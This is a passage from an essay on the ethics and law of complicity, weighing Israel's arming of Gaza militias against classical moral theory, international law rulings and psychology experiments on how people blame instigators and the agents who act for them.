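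Hugo Grotius, in *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625; English edition 2005), applied to war the rule that if it is wrong for a man to do something, it is also wrong to force or persuade him to do it. His examples are a subject who kills his prince, surrenders a town without authority or plunders his own countrymen. A general may be entitled to kill the enemy prince himself, but that does not entitle him to corrupt the prince's subject into doing it. If the subject volunteers without persuasion, however, the general may use him for anything the general could lawfully do himself.

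The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, writing in 1758, was more lenient in one respect. In *Of War*, the third book of his *Law of Nations*, he says that an enemy whose officers are bribed has no legal ground for complaint, because he could have chosen them more carefully. Vattel thinks a good conscience still forbids such bribery, except perhaps in a very just war to save one's country from ruin. He sees accepting a traitor's unsolicited offer as different, because "we do not seduce him". If the enemy is divided internally, he says, one may deal with one of the parties "without scruple" and take advantage of the right it thinks it has to harm the other.

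This last passage is the best historical support for Netanyahu. Gaza was divided long before the war, and a former Fatah policeman does not owe Hamas the loyalty that a subject owed his prince. If he does no wrong by fighting Hamas, asking him to fight does not induce him to sin. Looting, however, is wrong whoever does it, and plundering one's countrymen is one of Grotius's own examples. Grotius also lets a general use a volunteer only for acts the general may do himself, and the Israeli army may not rob Gazans or burn down their homes.

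### Whether supplying weapons is using or inducing

The clans' opposition to Hamas does not show that they were ready to attack it, since many people hate a government but never shoot at its police. If militiamen fought because Israel paid them and gave them territory, as the soldiers' testimony suggests, Israel induced at least some of the fighting. As with entrapment, much depends on what the direct agent was disposed to do before anyone approached him. Abu Musbah's group, if it is as independent as he says, is evidence that some Gazans needed no inducement, but he formed it more than a year after Netanyahu's statement.

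Aquinas lets the borrower go to a professional usurer because the usurer is already corrupt. By the same reasoning, Israel had a better excuse for using a gang that was already robbing convoys than for recruiting honest men. But the gang is also more likely to keep robbing people, which makes it a worse group to arm.

Giving weapons to someone already willing to fight is hard to call inducement, because it doesn't persuade him to do anything. But it is more than taking advantage of what he was going to do, because it lets him do more of it. Aquinas considers a similar case when he answers the objection that leaving money with a usurer is like leaving a sword with a madman. He says the depositor gives the usurer "matter for sin" and shares his guilt if the usurer has no other money to lend, but does nothing wrong if the usurer has plenty and the depositor only wants his money kept safe.

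By this test, the first handguns may have made little difference to the Popular Forces, who presumably already had guns if they were robbing convoys. Drones, air cover and a protected base beside the Israeli lines made more of a difference, because the militias could not have got these for themselves. The looters whom the air force officer watched were safe because an Israeli aircraft was overhead. He complained that he had to protect men whom the state was sending "to commit war crimes".

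Aquinas's examples also differ from Gaza in who gets hurt. The borrower is the usurer's victim, and the man who saves his life by telling thieves where his goods are loses his own property. The depositor is the exception, because the usurer might lend his money to others at interest, and Aquinas excuses the depositor only if his money adds nothing to the usurer's means. In Gaza, the people who lose their homes and belongings did not decide to use the militias, so Aquinas's permission to use another's sin is weakest for the abuses that matter most.

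### Truman's remark and standing by

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, before the United States had entered the war. The New York Times soon quoted Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, as saying that America should help Russia if Germany was winning and help Germany if Russia was winning, "and that way let them kill as many as possible". He added that he did not want to see Hitler victorious under any circumstances.

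Truman wanted to send help to whichever side was losing so that the war would go on longer, though people sometimes quote his remark as an example of standing back while two enemies destroy each other. A country that stands back may be glad of the deaths, and the gladness may be ugly, but it has not added to them. Both armies were already fighting for their own reasons, so Truman's plan could pass the test of not inducing anyone and still be appalling. Most of the men who died would have been conscripts, and the Soviet ones were defending their country against an invasion. In the end, the United States supplied the Soviet Union and never helped Germany.

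Israel's policy differs from Truman's because Israel has chosen a side. It wants the militias to weaken Hamas and has no evident reason to want militiamen dead. This makes its aim easier to defend, especially if the Hamas fighters they attack are liable to be killed. But some of Israel's critics suspect it of something like keeping both sides armed and fighting so that nobody can govern Gaza, which would be closer to Truman's policy.

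A party that stands by can also be culpable if it controls the area. In September 1982 the Israeli army, which then held west Beirut, let an allied Lebanese militia whose leader had just been assassinated into the Palestinian refugee camps of Sabra and Shatila. The militiamen massacred hundreds, possibly thousands, of civilians. An Israeli commission of inquiry under Yitzhak Kahan found in 1983 that one reason for sending the militia in was to avoid further Israeli losses. The commission did not find that any Israeli had intended the massacre, but it held Israel indirectly responsible because those in charge should have foreseen that the militia would take revenge and should have done more to stop it.

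Some soldiers who spoke to Michaeli and colleagues mentioned Sabra and Shatila as a warning. In both cases, Israel wanted to save its soldiers' lives and the militia had other reasons for fighting. The Kahan report treated that difference in motive as part of the danger. An army that sends in men who want revenge has to consider what they will do after they have done what the army wants.

### Kamm on acting because of an effect

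An official might say he never intended the looting. The philosopher Frances Kamm, in *Intricate Ethics* (2007), adds a distinction to double effect that could help him. She thinks a person can act *because* something will happen without acting *in order to* make it happen. She calls her revised principle the Doctrine of Triple Effect.

Her example is a woman who wants to give a party so that she and her friends can have fun. The party will leave a mess, and she would not give it if she had to clean up alone, but she realises that her friends will feel indebted and will help. She gives the party because they will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel indebted. Her goal is the fun, and their sense of debt removes her reason not to give the party.

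The difference can show in what else she would do. If she intended her friends to feel indebted, she would have a reason to make sure they did, perhaps by mentioning how much the food had cost. She would have no such plan if she were only counting on their feeling that way.

A senator in 1941 could have reasoned in the same way. Suppose he wants to arm the Soviet Union to defeat Germany, but fears that Stalin will then dominate Europe. He decides to vote for the arms once he realises that the war will also exhaust the Soviet army. He votes for them because Soviet soldiers will die, but not so that they will die. Truman's proposal is different, because anyone who switches his aid from side to side to keep the killing going is taking steps to produce it.

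The militias' attacks on Hamas do not fit it either. Israel pays for these attacks, supports them from the air, and hopes to use them as a means of protecting its soldiers. Because Israel intends the attacks, it has to defend them by arguing that the targets are legitimate.

Kamm's idea is more useful for the looting. Suppose officials want a militia to guard the ceasefire line but would not back one if Israel had to pay all its wages. They go ahead because the men will live partly off what they steal. On Kamm's view, the officials need not intend the thefts. Their response if the looting stopped would help to show whether they do. Raising the men's pay would suggest that they don't, while telling the men which streets had not yet been robbed would suggest that they do.

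The evidence on this is mixed. Reports that Israel pays the militias suggest that it does not depend on their looting. But *The Occupation's Proxies in Gaza*, a Palestinian analysis hostile to the militias, quotes an Israeli reserve general, Guy Hazout, who wrote that their real use was in cutting Hamas off from its supporters "through controlling the keys to resources and supply". One general's article is not government policy, but an official who agreed with him would have a reason to want the militias to control food and aid, and could hardly say he merely counted on it.

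Many philosophers find Kamm's distinction too fine. The officials relied on the theft without aiming at it, but that does not make the families who lose their flour any better off. Kamm can accept that, because her principle still requires the good to be great enough to justify the harm.

### Lepora and Goodin on degrees of complicity

Complicity in the militias' abuses can be a matter of degree. Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin set out a way to assess it in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). One of their main cases is the aid agencies that fed Rwandan refugees in 1994, in camps run partly by men who had carried out the genocide. The agencies did not want to help those men, but some of the food reached them.

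Lepora and Goodin hold that a person can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose. It is enough that he did something that could contribute to the wrong, and that he knew or should have known this. How much blame he deserves depends on four factors:

- *R*, his responsibility for his own act, which depends on how voluntary it was and what he knew or should have known.
- *B*, how bad the other person's wrong is.
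- *C*, how much his act contributed, which includes how central it was, how close to the wrong it came and whether it could be reversed.
- *S*, how far he shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

They combine the factors roughly as follows:

Blameworthiness = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

Suppose two officials approve the same delivery of rifles to a militia, which uses them to rob a neighbourhood and drive out its residents. Both act freely and have read the warnings, so R is 0.8 for each. Let B be 0.6 and C be 0.5. The first official wants only to protect soldiers and would be glad if the robbery never happened, so his S is 0 and his score is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.24. The second official wants the residents gone. If his S is 0.5, his score is 0.24 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.64.

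Nobody can really measure these quantities, but the formula shows how the factors combine. The first official's good motive keeps his second term at zero but does not reduce his first, so he is still to blame for a foreseeable contribution to a serious wrong. Because S is added rather than multiplied, it can increase his blame but cannot remove it.

People can also share a purpose without sharing a motive. A third official might want the neighbourhood emptied because Hamas fighters hide there and shoot at soldiers, while the militiamen empty it because they want to rob it. His motive is the same as the first official's and completely different from the militiamen's, but he shares their immediate purpose of driving people out, so his S is well above zero. If the army did coordinate with militiamen to expel residents, as the UN's information suggests, Netanyahu's point about saving soldiers'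 lives does not put the officials involved in the first group.

The formula's second term does not include B, so sharing the purpose of a petty theft could add as much blame as sharing the purpose of a massacre. To correct for this, anyone who uses the formula has to include the badness of the purpose in the score for S.

Lepora and Goodin also think that a person may be complicit and still do the right thing if enough good comes of it. An aid agency might be right to stay in the camps because leaving would starve the refugees. A defender of Israel's policy could similarly argue that a militia raid that takes a Hamas commander alive is better than a bomb that kills him and the family upstairs. This is a serious argument, but it depends on what Israel would otherwise have done, and the raid of 1 September ended in air strikes anyway. It also gives a reason to help the militias with raids like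 that one, but not to protect them while they loot.

### Article 16 and its limits

The UN's International Law Commission adopted the Articles on State Responsibility in 2001. Under Article 16, a state that aids another state in committing an internationally wrongful act is responsible for that aid on two conditions. It must know the circumstances of the act, and the act must be one that would also be wrongful if the aiding state did it. The second condition resembles Grotius's rule that a general may use a volunteer only for what the general could lawfully do himself.

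Lawyers disagree about whether an aiding state must intend to facilitate the wrongful act. The text requires only knowledge, but the Commission's commentary adds that the state must give the aid with a view to facilitating the act, which is much harder to prove. On the stricter reading, a government that sold weapons for profit, knowing that the buyer would use some of them unlawfully, might escape responsibility because it had no interest in the unlawful use.

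Article 16 applies only to aid from one state to another, so it does not cover Israel's aid to the clans. It could apply to a foreign government that knowingly helped Israel commit a wrong through the militias. Article 8 is more relevant to the militias' own acts, because it makes a state responsible for what people do on its instructions or under its direction or control.

The leading case on arming irregular fighters is *Nicaragua v. United States*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1986. The United States had armed and trained the contras, rebels who were trying to overthrow Nicaragua's government. The court held that the United States was not responsible for the contras' abuses in general, because it lacked effective control of the operations in which those abuses occurred. But the United States was responsible for its own acts, including the arming and training, which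 broke the rules against using force and intervening in another country.

The American government said it was only trying to stop Nicaragua from sending weapons to rebels in El Salvador. The court was prepared to accept that the Americans and the contras might have had different goals, but it held that supporting armed bands to coerce another state is unlawful intervention "whether or not the political objective" of the supporting state goes as far as theirs. A court could not simply apply this to Gaza, where Israel was already at war with Hamas and Hamas does not head a recognised state. But it is one of the few rulings that directly address an instigator whose aims differ from those of the people it arms, and the court did not excuse the United States because of that difference.

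Israel may also have duties because of where the militias operate. In 2005 the same court held Uganda responsible for failing to stop abuses in the part of the Congo it occupied, even those by rebel groups acting on their own account. If Israel is an occupying power in the half of Gaza its army holds, it has to restrain the militias there whether or not it directs them. If it does direct them, their abuses may legally count as Israel's own. A court that heard the drone officer's evidence would want to know what the Shin Bet agent with him had told the men in the trucks to do, and whether the agent could have called them off when they started setting fires.

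## Experiments on how people blame instigators and direct agents

People who judge a case from a short description seem to infer who was in control partly from what the instigator wanted, even if he never gave an order. The main evidence is five experiments that Phillips and Shaw reported in *Manipulating morality* (2015).

### The planned famine and the accidental one

The first experiment used a story about a small Eastern European country in the 1950s. The government destroys farm machinery and sets fire to food stores, and a city runs out of food. A group of industrial workers hear on the government news channel that a nearby village has a surplus. They raid it, stealing food and killing innocent people. In one version, the government wants revenge on a neighbouring country and has planned the famine and the raid to start a war. In the other, it is trying to make the country richer, destroys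 the machinery and food by mistake, and feels terrible about the result. The government is an instigator only in the first version. Nothing in either version suggests that the workers know what the government wants.

Phillips and Shaw recruited 78 American adults through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each person read one version and rated how much the workers, and then the government, should be blamed. The government got more blame for the planned famine (a mean of 6.27) than for the accidental one (5.05). The workers got less blame when the government had planned the raid (4.35) than when it had not (5.32). The difference in the workers' blame was about 0.6 standard deviations, which psychologists usually count as medium-sized.

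The two stories differ in the government's motive as well as its intention, since one government is vengeful and the other means well. Readers of the planned version may also suspect that the government broadcast the news about the surplus to send the workers there, in which case it did more to them than the careless government did.

The second experiment, with 334 people, avoided both problems by keeping the government's vengeful plan in both versions. The government wants the workers to raid a village called Shaki, and the news reports that Shaki has food to spare. In one version the workers raid Shaki. In the other they raid Nobi, on the opposite side of the country, to the government's dismay. Blame for the government hardly changed (6.05 and 6.01), but the workers were blamed slightly less for raiding Shaki (3.89) than for raiding Nobi (4.27). Phillips and Shaw conclude that an instigator's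 intention reduces blame for the direct agent only when the act closely matches that intention.

This small difference has another possible explanation. The workers who raid Shaki go where they have heard there is a surplus. The story mentions no surplus at Nobi. The workers who go there may therefore be taking food from people who have none to spare, which seems worse whatever the government wanted.

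The first result is harder to dismiss because Phillips and Shaw found it repeatedly, and their later experiments added three new pairs of stories:

| Experiment | People | Mean blame for the direct agent, act planned by someone else | Mean blame, act not planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 4.35 | 5.32 |
| 2 (Shaki or Nobi) | 334 | 3.89 | 4.27 |
| 3 | 123 | 4.21 | 5.06 |
| 4b (four pairs of stories) | 405 | 4.48 | 5.21 |
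| 5 (four pairs of stories) | 300 | 4.20 | 5.15 |

### Control, shared blame and hunger

Phillips and Shaw thought that people blamed the workers less because they saw the government as controlling the workers. In the third experiment, participants also rated their agreement that the government "made" the workers attack, that it caused them to attack, and that they attacked because of it. Agreement averaged 5.02 for the planned famine and 3.98 for the accident. The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the difference between two groups a third measure can account for. When they accounted for these ratings, the gap in blame for the workers shrank from 0.85 to 0.58.

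A rival explanation is that people have a fixed amount of blame to assign, so the more they blame a wicked government, the less they blame the workers. The fourth experiment tested this in two rounds, with 189 and then 405 participants. Participants thought much worse of the instigator when he had intended the act, but their ratings of whether he had *made* the direct agent do it, rather than how badly they thought of him, explained why they blamed the agent less. The second experiment also counts against a fixed amount of blame, because the workers' blame changed while the government's stayed the same.

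Participants might instead have imagined that a planned famine was more severe than an accidental one. In the fifth experiment, some of them rated how much the situation, meaning the lack of food and the ruined machinery, had caused the attack. Their ratings were about the same whether the famine was planned or accidental, although they thought the government was more in charge when it was planned.

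Mediation analysis cannot prove whether people judged cause or blame first. In the last two experiments, everyone rated the direct agent's blame before answering any question about causes, so some people may have decided to be lenient and then found a reason. Other psychologists have found that people tend to pick the most blameworthy act as the main cause of a bad outcome. In a similar debate in law, some legal realists hold that when a judge calls an act the "proximate cause" of a harm, the judge is only announcing that the person who did it is legally responsible. *Proximate Cause Explained* rejects this position as extreme. If "the government made them do it" were likewise only a verdict about responsibility, it could not explain why people blamed the workers less.

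Martin and Cushman (2016), in *Why we forgive what can't be controlled*, offer some independent support for the causal explanation. In one of their stories, a doctor can publish a prestigious paper if his patient fails to recover. One available treatment has a 66% chance of success and the other has a 33% chance. In one version he chooses the better treatment. In the other he has to use it because the patient is allergic to the medicine in the alternative. In stories like this one, when things went badly, participants wanted more punishment for the person who freely chose the right course than for the person who had no choice. The one who chose had shown better intentions, so suspicion about what he wanted cannot explain the difference. Martin and Cushman attribute it to his larger causal role.

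The doctor with one treatment available has fewer options than the doctor with two, but the workers have the same options in both versions of the famine.

An earlier experiment by David Lagnado and Shelley Channon, published in 2008, found no such leniency. In the scenario, a wife gives her sick husband an overdose and calls an ambulance, the ambulance centre ignores the call, and he dies. Participants blamed the centre no less when the overdose was deliberate than when it was a mistake. Phillips and Shaw point out that the wife wanted her husband dead but did not plan for the centre to ignore her call. On their account, people excuse the direct agent only if the instigator intended the agent's act and not just its result.

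### Acting through someone else

In 1981 Frank Fincham and Thomas Shultz studied chains of events in which one person's act leads to another's. People blamed the first person less when the second did the harm voluntarily. This resembles the legal rule that a free and informed act breaks the causal chain.

*Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (Paharia, Kassam and colleagues, 2009) begins with a real example. In 2005 the drug company Merck sold the rights to two cancer drugs to a smaller company, Ovation, which raised the price. Some patients' monthly costs rose from $160 to $1,100. In the experiment, 150 people read about a company with a cancer drug that sold for $3 a pill. Some read that the company raised the price to $9, and on average they rated its behaviour 6.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is very unethical. Others read that it sold the rights to a smaller firm, which raised the price to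 $15. They rated the original company 5.05 on average, although patients ended up paying more. People who read both versions side by side thought selling the rights was worse. Stories about contaminated land and a polluting factory produced the same reversal.

A company that sells a drug to another firm may not know what the buyer will do with it, and that would be a good reason to judge it less harshly. To test this, Paharia and colleagues asked 518 people in Kentucky to each judge one of four versions of a story in which the drug's final price was always $9. Higher ratings meant harsher judgments. The company was rated 7.45 when it raised the price itself, 5.85 when it sold the drug to a firm that raised the price, and 6.35 when it sold the drug knowing what the buyer would charge. When it kept the drug and paid another firm to sell it at $9 under contract, the rating was 6.62, significantly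 below 7.45. But when 43 other people rated all four versions together, they judged the company almost equally harshly for raising the price itself (5.92), selling with full knowledge (5.77) and using a contractor (5.76). They were more lenient only when the story didn't say what the company had known (4.56).

Economists have found a similar effect in games with real money. In a 2012 study by Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher, the first of four players could give everyone 5 points, or give himself and a second player 9 each and the other two 1 each. He could also let the second player decide. One of the other two could then pay to reduce the other players' earnings. When the second player made the unfair choice, the losers punished mainly him and punished the player who had delegated the decision much less. Players seem to have expected this, since avoiding punishment was a strong motive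 for delegating.

The first player in that game could say he had hoped for a fair decision. *Delegating to a Powerless Intermediary* removes this excuse by giving the intermediary only unfair outcomes to choose from. Selfish players who delegated still received less punishment and earned more than those who chose an unfair outcome themselves. The intermediary received more punishment than when the first player chose directly.

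*Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman, 2011) went further by using completely passive intermediaries. A third party could punish a player for keeping money from a poorer one. Third parties punished less when an intermediary stood between the two, even though the poorest player then got less money. Each subject played the game four times, once in each role, so they had every chance to understand the arrangement. A separate study found that people also rewarded charitable giving less when it went through an intermediary, so they do not seem to be looking only for excuses.

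Delegation can also change how people behave. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide. Recipients got significantly less from the agents, and in many cases almost nothing. In a variant of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, people were more willing to have a victim shocked if someone else gave the shocks. But delegation does not always hurt the recipient. Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020), in *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, let people choose whether to delegate, and those who kept the decision gave less than the agents did, apparently because the selfish people preferred to decide for themselves.

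### Why both patterns can hold

People blame the direct agent less in the famine story if an instigator planned his act, and they blame the instigator less in the drug story if he works through a direct agent. These results don't conflict, because the comparisons differ. Phillips and Shaw compare a direct agent whose act somebody planned with one whose act nobody planned, while Paharia and colleagues compare someone who works through another person with someone who does the harm himself. People could therefore blame Hobbs less than if the wind had blown a misleading letter onto his doorstep, and also blame Carver less than if he had swung the spade himself.

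People do not have to divide a fixed amount of blame between an instigator and an agent, so they can blame both less in the same case. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events* (Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado, 2024) used a story loosely based on an English contract killing. Adam tells Ben to attack Veronica and make it look like an accident, and she dies of her injuries. When 90 British participants freely rated each man's blame from 0 to 100, the averages were 83.4 for Adam and 91.0 for Ben, which add up to far more than 100.

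Ben also scored higher for causal responsibility and deserved punishment. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) suggests that someone who carries out another person's plan may attract so much blame because he works out where, when and how to do it, causes the harm directly, and knows what he is trying to accomplish, "if not why".

In a further experiment with 136 people, Cheung and colleagues varied what each man wanted. When Adam had told Ben only to rough Veronica up, Adam's blame averaged 85.2 and Ben's 94.0. When Adam wanted her dead, the averages were 91.9 and 92.3, a difference that was not significant. This held whether or not Ben meant to kill her. People apparently blame an instigator who intends the death almost as much as the man who carries it out. They might still blame him less than a man who kills alone, but Cheung and colleagues did not test this.

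Their figures may also show the leniency that Phillips and Shaw found. Ratings of the punishment Ben deserved averaged 94.4 when Adam wanted only an assault and 89.5 when Adam wanted a death, but Cheung and colleagues do not report whether that difference is significant. Ben also differs from the hungry workers in that he knows somebody has given him a job.

In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Murray and Lombrozo (2017) examined the components of manipulation separately in seven experiments, each with 480 people. In one of their six stories, a man named Cedric is having breakfast outside a Manhattan bistro. A tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops a nut, which lands in a businessman's coffee. The businessman jumps up and knocks over the table, and Cedric falls and dies. The researchers varied what the tourist and the businessman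 foresaw and intended. They averaged ratings of causation, free will, blame and moral responsibility into one score from 1 to 7.

The businessman's score did not reliably change when a person replaced the pigeon as the first cause, when the tourist dropped the nut on purpose without thinking about the result, or when the tourist foresaw that the businessman would jump. It fell slightly, from 4.93 to 4.53, when the tourist wanted the businessman to jump. When the businessman meant to kill Cedric, his score was 5.44 if the tourist foresaw the death and 4.87 if the tourist wanted it too.

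By far the largest drop came when the tourist used a drug that made the businessman want to kill. The businessman's score for an intentional killing was 3.63 in that case, compared with 5.42 when the tourist used only the nut. Murray and Lombrozo call this *bypassing*, because the drug avoids the businessman's normal reasoning. When the second person intended the death, his average fell below the middle of the scale only in cases with bypassing. The government in the famine story bypasses nobody's reasoning, which fits its modest effect on the workers' blame.

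The effect also occurred in the other direction. Participants held the tourist less responsible when the businessman intended Cedric's death, although the businessman had no influence over a nut already in the air. This is hard for Phillips and Shaw to explain, because if control from a distance accounted for every such reduction, the direct agent's intention should not reduce the instigator's responsibility. Except in cases of bypassing, Murray and Lombrozo found no significant difference in size between the two effects.

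They suggest that people judge responsibility partly by how reliably someone's intentions lead to the outcome. Romeo will find a way round a wall that separates him from Juliet, because he wants to reach her. Likewise, a government that wants a raid would probably try something else if the workers stayed at home, so the raid depends less on the workers' choice. An employer who hires a killer has less control over the outcome than one who fires the gun himself, since the killer might change his mind. Both effects can occur in the same case, which is why the instigator and the direct agent can each be judged less responsible.

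### Evidence or error

Philosophers disagree about how much weight such reactions deserve. The question matters partly because of the manipulation argument, which Derk Pereboom developed in an influential form in 2001. He argues that a person manipulated into killing is not responsible, and that manipulation does not differ in any relevant way from ordinary causes such as genes and upbringing. He concludes that if the past and the laws of nature settle everything people do, nobody is responsible for anything. Murray and Lombrozo reply that people in their experiments denied responsibility for an intended killing only when the manipulation bypassed the killer's reasoning, and that ordinary causes work through a person's reasoning. They thereby treat the reactions of over three thousand members of the public as evidence about responsibility, or at least about a premise that appeals to intuition.

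Someone who takes the same view of the famine story could say that the workers who carried out the government's plan were partly its instruments, and so bear less of the responsibility. Courts already accept this for the courier with the bomb, but the workers, unlike the courier, knew they were killing people.

The opposing view, which Phillips and Shaw trace to Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen (2004), is that a manipulator's intentions are irrelevant if the agent's situation was the same. In both versions, the workers were equally hungry, heard the same news and made the same choice. If blame depends on the reasons a person acted on, as Scanlon thinks, the workers should be blamed equally.

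Suppose a woman whose brother died in the raid has always believed that the famine was an accident. Years later, she reads in an archive that the government planned it. She now has a much stronger complaint against the government, but she has learned nothing new about the man who killed her brother, so it would be odd for her to tell him that she had blamed him too much.

That man has also learned that the government starved him in order to use him, and he can fairly resent it. His grievance is a reason to feel sorry for him, and perhaps to punish the officials first. It does not reduce what he owes the villagers, though people may mistake it for an excuse.

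Murray and Lombrozo's explanation supports the same conclusion. Even if people do judge responsibility by how reliably an intention leads to its result, this seems a poor standard for excusing a direct agent. If an employer has a second killer waiting in case the first loses his nerve, the victim's death depends less on the first killer's choice, but that choice is just as bad and he is just as guilty.

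Leniency towards people caught up in someone else's plan may still be a sensible habit. Instigators usually choose whom to approach, what to tell them and when they are weakest, so a planned temptation will often be harder to resist than an accidental one. People who hear that a crime was planned therefore have some reason to suspect pressure that the story doesn't mention. Participants in the fifth famine experiment did not rate the situation as more powerful when somebody had planned it, which counts against the idea that they were lenient because they suspected such pressure. But a habit can affect people's judgments without changing what they say about the facts, so participants may have applied a rule that works fairly well in life to a story written so that it would not apply.

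Phillips and Shaw gave each participant only one version of a story. Showing participants both versions, as Paharia and colleagues did with the drug companies, could help to settle whether the difference in blame is a mistake. If people read about the planned and accidental famines together and still thought that the workers deserved less blame for the planned raid, their reaction would be harder to call a mistake. If the difference disappeared, the case for a mistake would be stronger, though not conclusive, because Paharia and colleagues warn that comparing cases can make people neglect something they recognise better by intuition.

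With the drug companies, they argue that blaming someone less for working through another person is a bias. People preferred the indirect sale when they saw one version and condemned it when they saw both, and these judgments cannot both be right. Some leniency towards an instigator is reasonable if he may not have known what the other person would do, and the 43 people who rated all four versions showed only this leniency. The games with passive and powerless intermediaries are even harder to defend as evidence about responsibility, because a selfish player is no less selfish when his decision passes through someone who cannot make it fairer.

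Phillips and Shaw suggest that jurors may blame a defendant less if the police tempted him in order to make him commit a crime than if they tempted him by accident. This reaction might help explain why the entrapment defence appeals to people, though not why it applies only when the tempter acts for the government. If the reaction is an error, a judge has no reason to build it into the law.

None of these experiments changes an instigator's motive while keeping his intention the same. The first famine story changes both, and the second changes neither. Another of Paharia and colleagues' drug company experiments, with 142 participants, comes closest. Before rating the company's behaviour, some of those who read about the indirect sale considered whether it had sold the rights to avoid bad publicity. They rated its behaviour at 5.42, compared with 4.40 from people who considered the motive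 only afterwards. The sale and the price were the same, so thinking about a shabby motive made the act, or the company, look worse.

Participants in that experiment judged how "unethical" the company's behaviour was, a word that could describe either a forbidden act or a blameworthy company. Phillips and Shaw asked about blame, not about what anyone was permitted to do. Sinnott-Armstrong, Mallon and colleagues (2008) did ask about wrongness in *Intention, temporal order, and moral judgments*, and found that an agent's intentions affect whether people judge an act morally wrong. People who accepted double effect would answer this way, but the doctrine's critics could say that the participants were confusing the act with the person.

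A direct test of motive would need to compare two governments that both plan the raid on Shaki, one for revenge and the other because the village is about to attack its neighbours. If people excuse the workers because of the government's intention, they should excuse the workers equally in both stories, even if they judge the two governments differently.
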